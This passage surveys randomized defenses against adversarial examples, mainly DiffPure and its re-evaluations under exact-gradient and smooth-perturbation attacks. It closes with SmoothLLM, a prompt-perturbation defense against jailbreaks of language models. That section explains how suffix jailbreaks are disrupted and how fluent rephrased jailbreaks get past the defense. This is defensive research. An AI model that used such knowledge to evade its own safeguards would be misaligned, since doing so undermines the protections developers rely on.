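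In *Randomization matters* (2020), Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues described attack and defense as a game that penalizes the attacker for perturbing images. They proved that, under mild conditions on the data, for any deterministic classifier, some randomized classifier does better. They also trained a random mixture of networks that did better than adversarial training in their tests. In *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021), Pinot, Meunier and colleagues studied classifiers whose output distribution changes little when the input does, a property that added noise can provide.

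In *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) disputed the practical gain from random mixtures. The average gradient of two networks can point in a direction that fools neither, so PGD on the average may fail even when a good perturbation exists. Their attack processes the networks one after another. Against this attack, random mixtures were more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network.

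Gnecco Heredia, Pydi and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Role of Randomization in Adversarially Robust Classification* that for any randomized classifier with two classes, some deterministic classifier is at least as robust. Let h(x) be the probability that the random classifier returns class 1, and consider the deterministic classifiers that return class 1 when h(x) is above a threshold t between 0 and 1. If an attacker can lower h from 0.9 to 0.6 on an image of class 1, the random classifier is wrong 40% of the time. The deterministic classifiers are wrong for thresholds from 0.6 to 1, which is 40% of the range. The random classifier's error under attack is therefore the average of the deterministic classifiers' errors, so at least one of them must do as well as the random classifier.

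This does not contradict Pinot and colleagues' theorem, because the averaging argument assumes that perturbations within the limit carry no penalty for the attacker. When they do carry one, a perturbation that works only half the time may not be worth making. Randomization can also save computation. The deterministic classifier must compute h(x), which may require running every network in the mixture, while the random one runs only the network it has picked.

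### Small noise against attackers who can only query

In 2021, Byun, Go and Kim proposed adding a little Gaussian noise to each query to disrupt the score comparisons that attacks such as NES use to estimate gradients. The defense needs no training or extra passes through the network. They reported that it stopped most of the eight query attacks they tested on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

A rough calculation shows why so little noise is enough. Suppose the attacker shifts each pixel value by a random amount of about 0.001, then by the same amount in the opposite direction, and compares the two scores. If the network is close to linear at this scale, noise of σ = 0.02 changes the comparison about 14 times as much as the attacker's shift. The attacker would have to repeat each comparison about 200 times and average the results to make the effect of the noise as small as that of the shift.

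An attacker could get around this by using shifts as large as the noise, provided the scores still change smoothly over that distance, or by attacking a similar network and transferring the result. Gao and colleagues add that an attacker may be able to work out which random changes a system makes and average over them on a local copy. They still agree with Lucas and colleagues that randomness makes attacks with few queries harder. That benefit has to be weighed against the extra chances that random answers give an attacker who resubmits an image.

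### DiffPure

The most prominent uncertified defense of recent years, DiffPure, uses a diffusion model. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, add Gaussian noise to the image, remove it over many small denoising steps and classify the result with an ordinary network. Each denoising step adds some fresh noise. Unlike the certified diffusion denoisers, DiffPure uses many steps instead of one and gives its answer after a single run.

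Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distributions of adversarial and clean images closer together, or at least never moves them apart. The proof does not establish how close the distributions are at the noise level used, and it does not cover the denoising steps, which an attacker can also influence. The evidence for the defense was therefore mainly experimental. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure kept 70.64% accuracy at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design without extra data. On ImageNet, it kept 40.9% to 44.4% at 4/255, depending on the classifier.

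These numbers depended on an approximate gradient. Ordinary backpropagation stores every intermediate result, which takes too much memory over dozens of denoising steps. Nie and colleagues instead used the adjoint method, which calculates the gradient by solving a second equation backwards from the final image. This gradient is accurate only if the numerical solver's errors are small. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) singled out this dependence as a reason for doubt.

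Nie and colleagues also tried a version whose denoising steps add no noise. Its accuracy under attack was only 39.86%, and they concluded that randomness was important. The lower accuracy could also occur if the attack worked better on the less random version, and later results favour that explanation.

### DiffPure under exact gradients

Gradient checkpointing solves the memory problem without approximating the gradient. It stores only the image after each denoising step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. Using checkpointing and many random draws per attack step, *ADBM* (2024) measured DiffPure's accuracy under attack at 41% to 46%, depending on the number of denoising steps and how they were run.

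In a later evaluation, *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in earlier uses of checkpointing, such as rounding that made the denoiser run at slightly different times on the forward and backward passes. The newest figures, from May 2026, are in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations* (Du, Hill and Cai, 2026). The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. The studies used different samples of 256 to 512 images, and Kassis and colleagues used a larger classifier.

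| Evaluation | Gradient | What counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method | One run | 70.6% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | Vote over 10 runs | 39.5% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Exact | All 10 runs | 17.2% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | Average over 50 runs | 42.8% |

The two averaged results agree well and are close to the 39.86% for the less random version in 2022. Most of the apparent benefit of random denoising had come from a weak attack. BPDA is even weaker. Approximating DiffPure with the identity function, it left the defense at 86.1% in Du and colleagues' tests. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that the identity is a poor approximation because diffusion models noticeably change even clean images.

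The 17.2% reflects the risk from repeated tries, because Kassis and colleagues checked ten runs at every step of the attack and stopped at the first error. Du and colleagues warn that counting the first broken image can make an attack look stronger than it is. But chance alone does not explain the result, because 89% of clean images were classified correctly on all ten runs.

On ImageNet, Du and colleagues tested two classifiers at a limit of 4/255, using only 100 images. They found accuracies of 22% and 34%, down from the original 40.9% and 44.4%. They also attacked the energy-based defense from *Stochastic Security*, which Hill had helped to develop, and reduced its accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the 54.9% first reported to 6.1%.

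DiffPure held up better on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. Under exact gradients, Du and colleagues measured 70.0% accuracy for a single run and 77.7% when they averaged 50 runs. The averaged figure is almost the same as the 78.6% claimed in 2022 and level with good adversarial training. Against the stronger ℓ∞ attack, averaging lowered accuracy slightly, from 45.7% to 42.8%, because most runs on the typical broken image were already wrong.

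Researchers disagree about whether EOT is the right attack here. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that averaging over all runs gives a poor attack direction, and that an attack should concentrate on the vulnerable runs. Kassis and colleagues found no consistent advantage for this selective attack when they used corrected gradients. Under a vote over ten runs, it left DiffPure with 38.3% robust accuracy and plain EOT left it with 39.5%, a difference of three images. Against GDMP, another diffusion defense, plain EOT was stronger, leaving 16.8% compared with 25.4% for the selective attack.

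### Smooth perturbations and newer purifiers

Kassis and colleagues also tried perturbations without an ℓ∞ or ℓ2 limit. Ordinary attacks change neighbouring pixels in unrelated ways, which added noise can mask. Their attack instead applies a chain of adjustable blurring filters, with separate weights for each pixel, to produce smooth changes over larger areas. It uses a learned measure of visual similarity to keep the result close to the original. Under this attack, DiffPure's accuracy was at most 3.1% on CIFAR-10, even with a vote over 128 runs, and zero on ImageNet. Putting an adversarially trained classifier after the diffusion model did not help.

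These perturbations can be much longer than those in the other tests, so the results can't be compared with accuracy at a fixed limit. They matter because Nie and colleagues had presented purification as a defense against any kind of attack. *TARO* (2026) confirms that the smooth attack reduces the accuracy of both DiffPure and one-step denoising to 0%. The certificates for one-step denoising still hold, because they cover only short ℓ2 perturbations. The paper reports that its own purifier, which optimizes the image using a diffusion model, remains substantially more robust.

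Other new purifiers change how the noise is used. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) adds different amounts to different pixels and reports that its method beats most adversarial training by a wide margin. *NADD* (2026) amplifies the noise and tests with 20 draws per step, but uses the adjoint method where exact gradients take too much computation. *PurSAMERE* (2026) instead makes purification deterministic, so that the attacker knows even the random seed, but its white-box attack still relies on BPDA. Given what happened to DiffPure, exact-gradient attacks by other teams would be better evidence about all of these methods than their developers' own tests.

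### Random changes to prompts

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) applies the noisy vote to language models. It is meant to stop jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its developers trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks append a string of odd characters found by automated search, and these strings often stop working after small changes. SmoothLLM changes random characters in several copies of a prompt, runs the model on each copy and checks whether most of the answers comply with the harmful request. It then returns an answer that agrees with the majority.

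Robey and colleagues reported that the best-known attack of this type succeeded less than 1% of the time against the defense, which also resisted a version of the attack that they had adapted to it. The defense worked less well against jailbreaks that rephrase a request in fluent language, because these stay understandable after a few typing errors. The method's guarantee assumes that changing a certain number of characters makes the attack fail. Gaussian smoothing requires only a limit on the size of the perturbation, but a fluent rewrite of a prompt is not a comparably small change.
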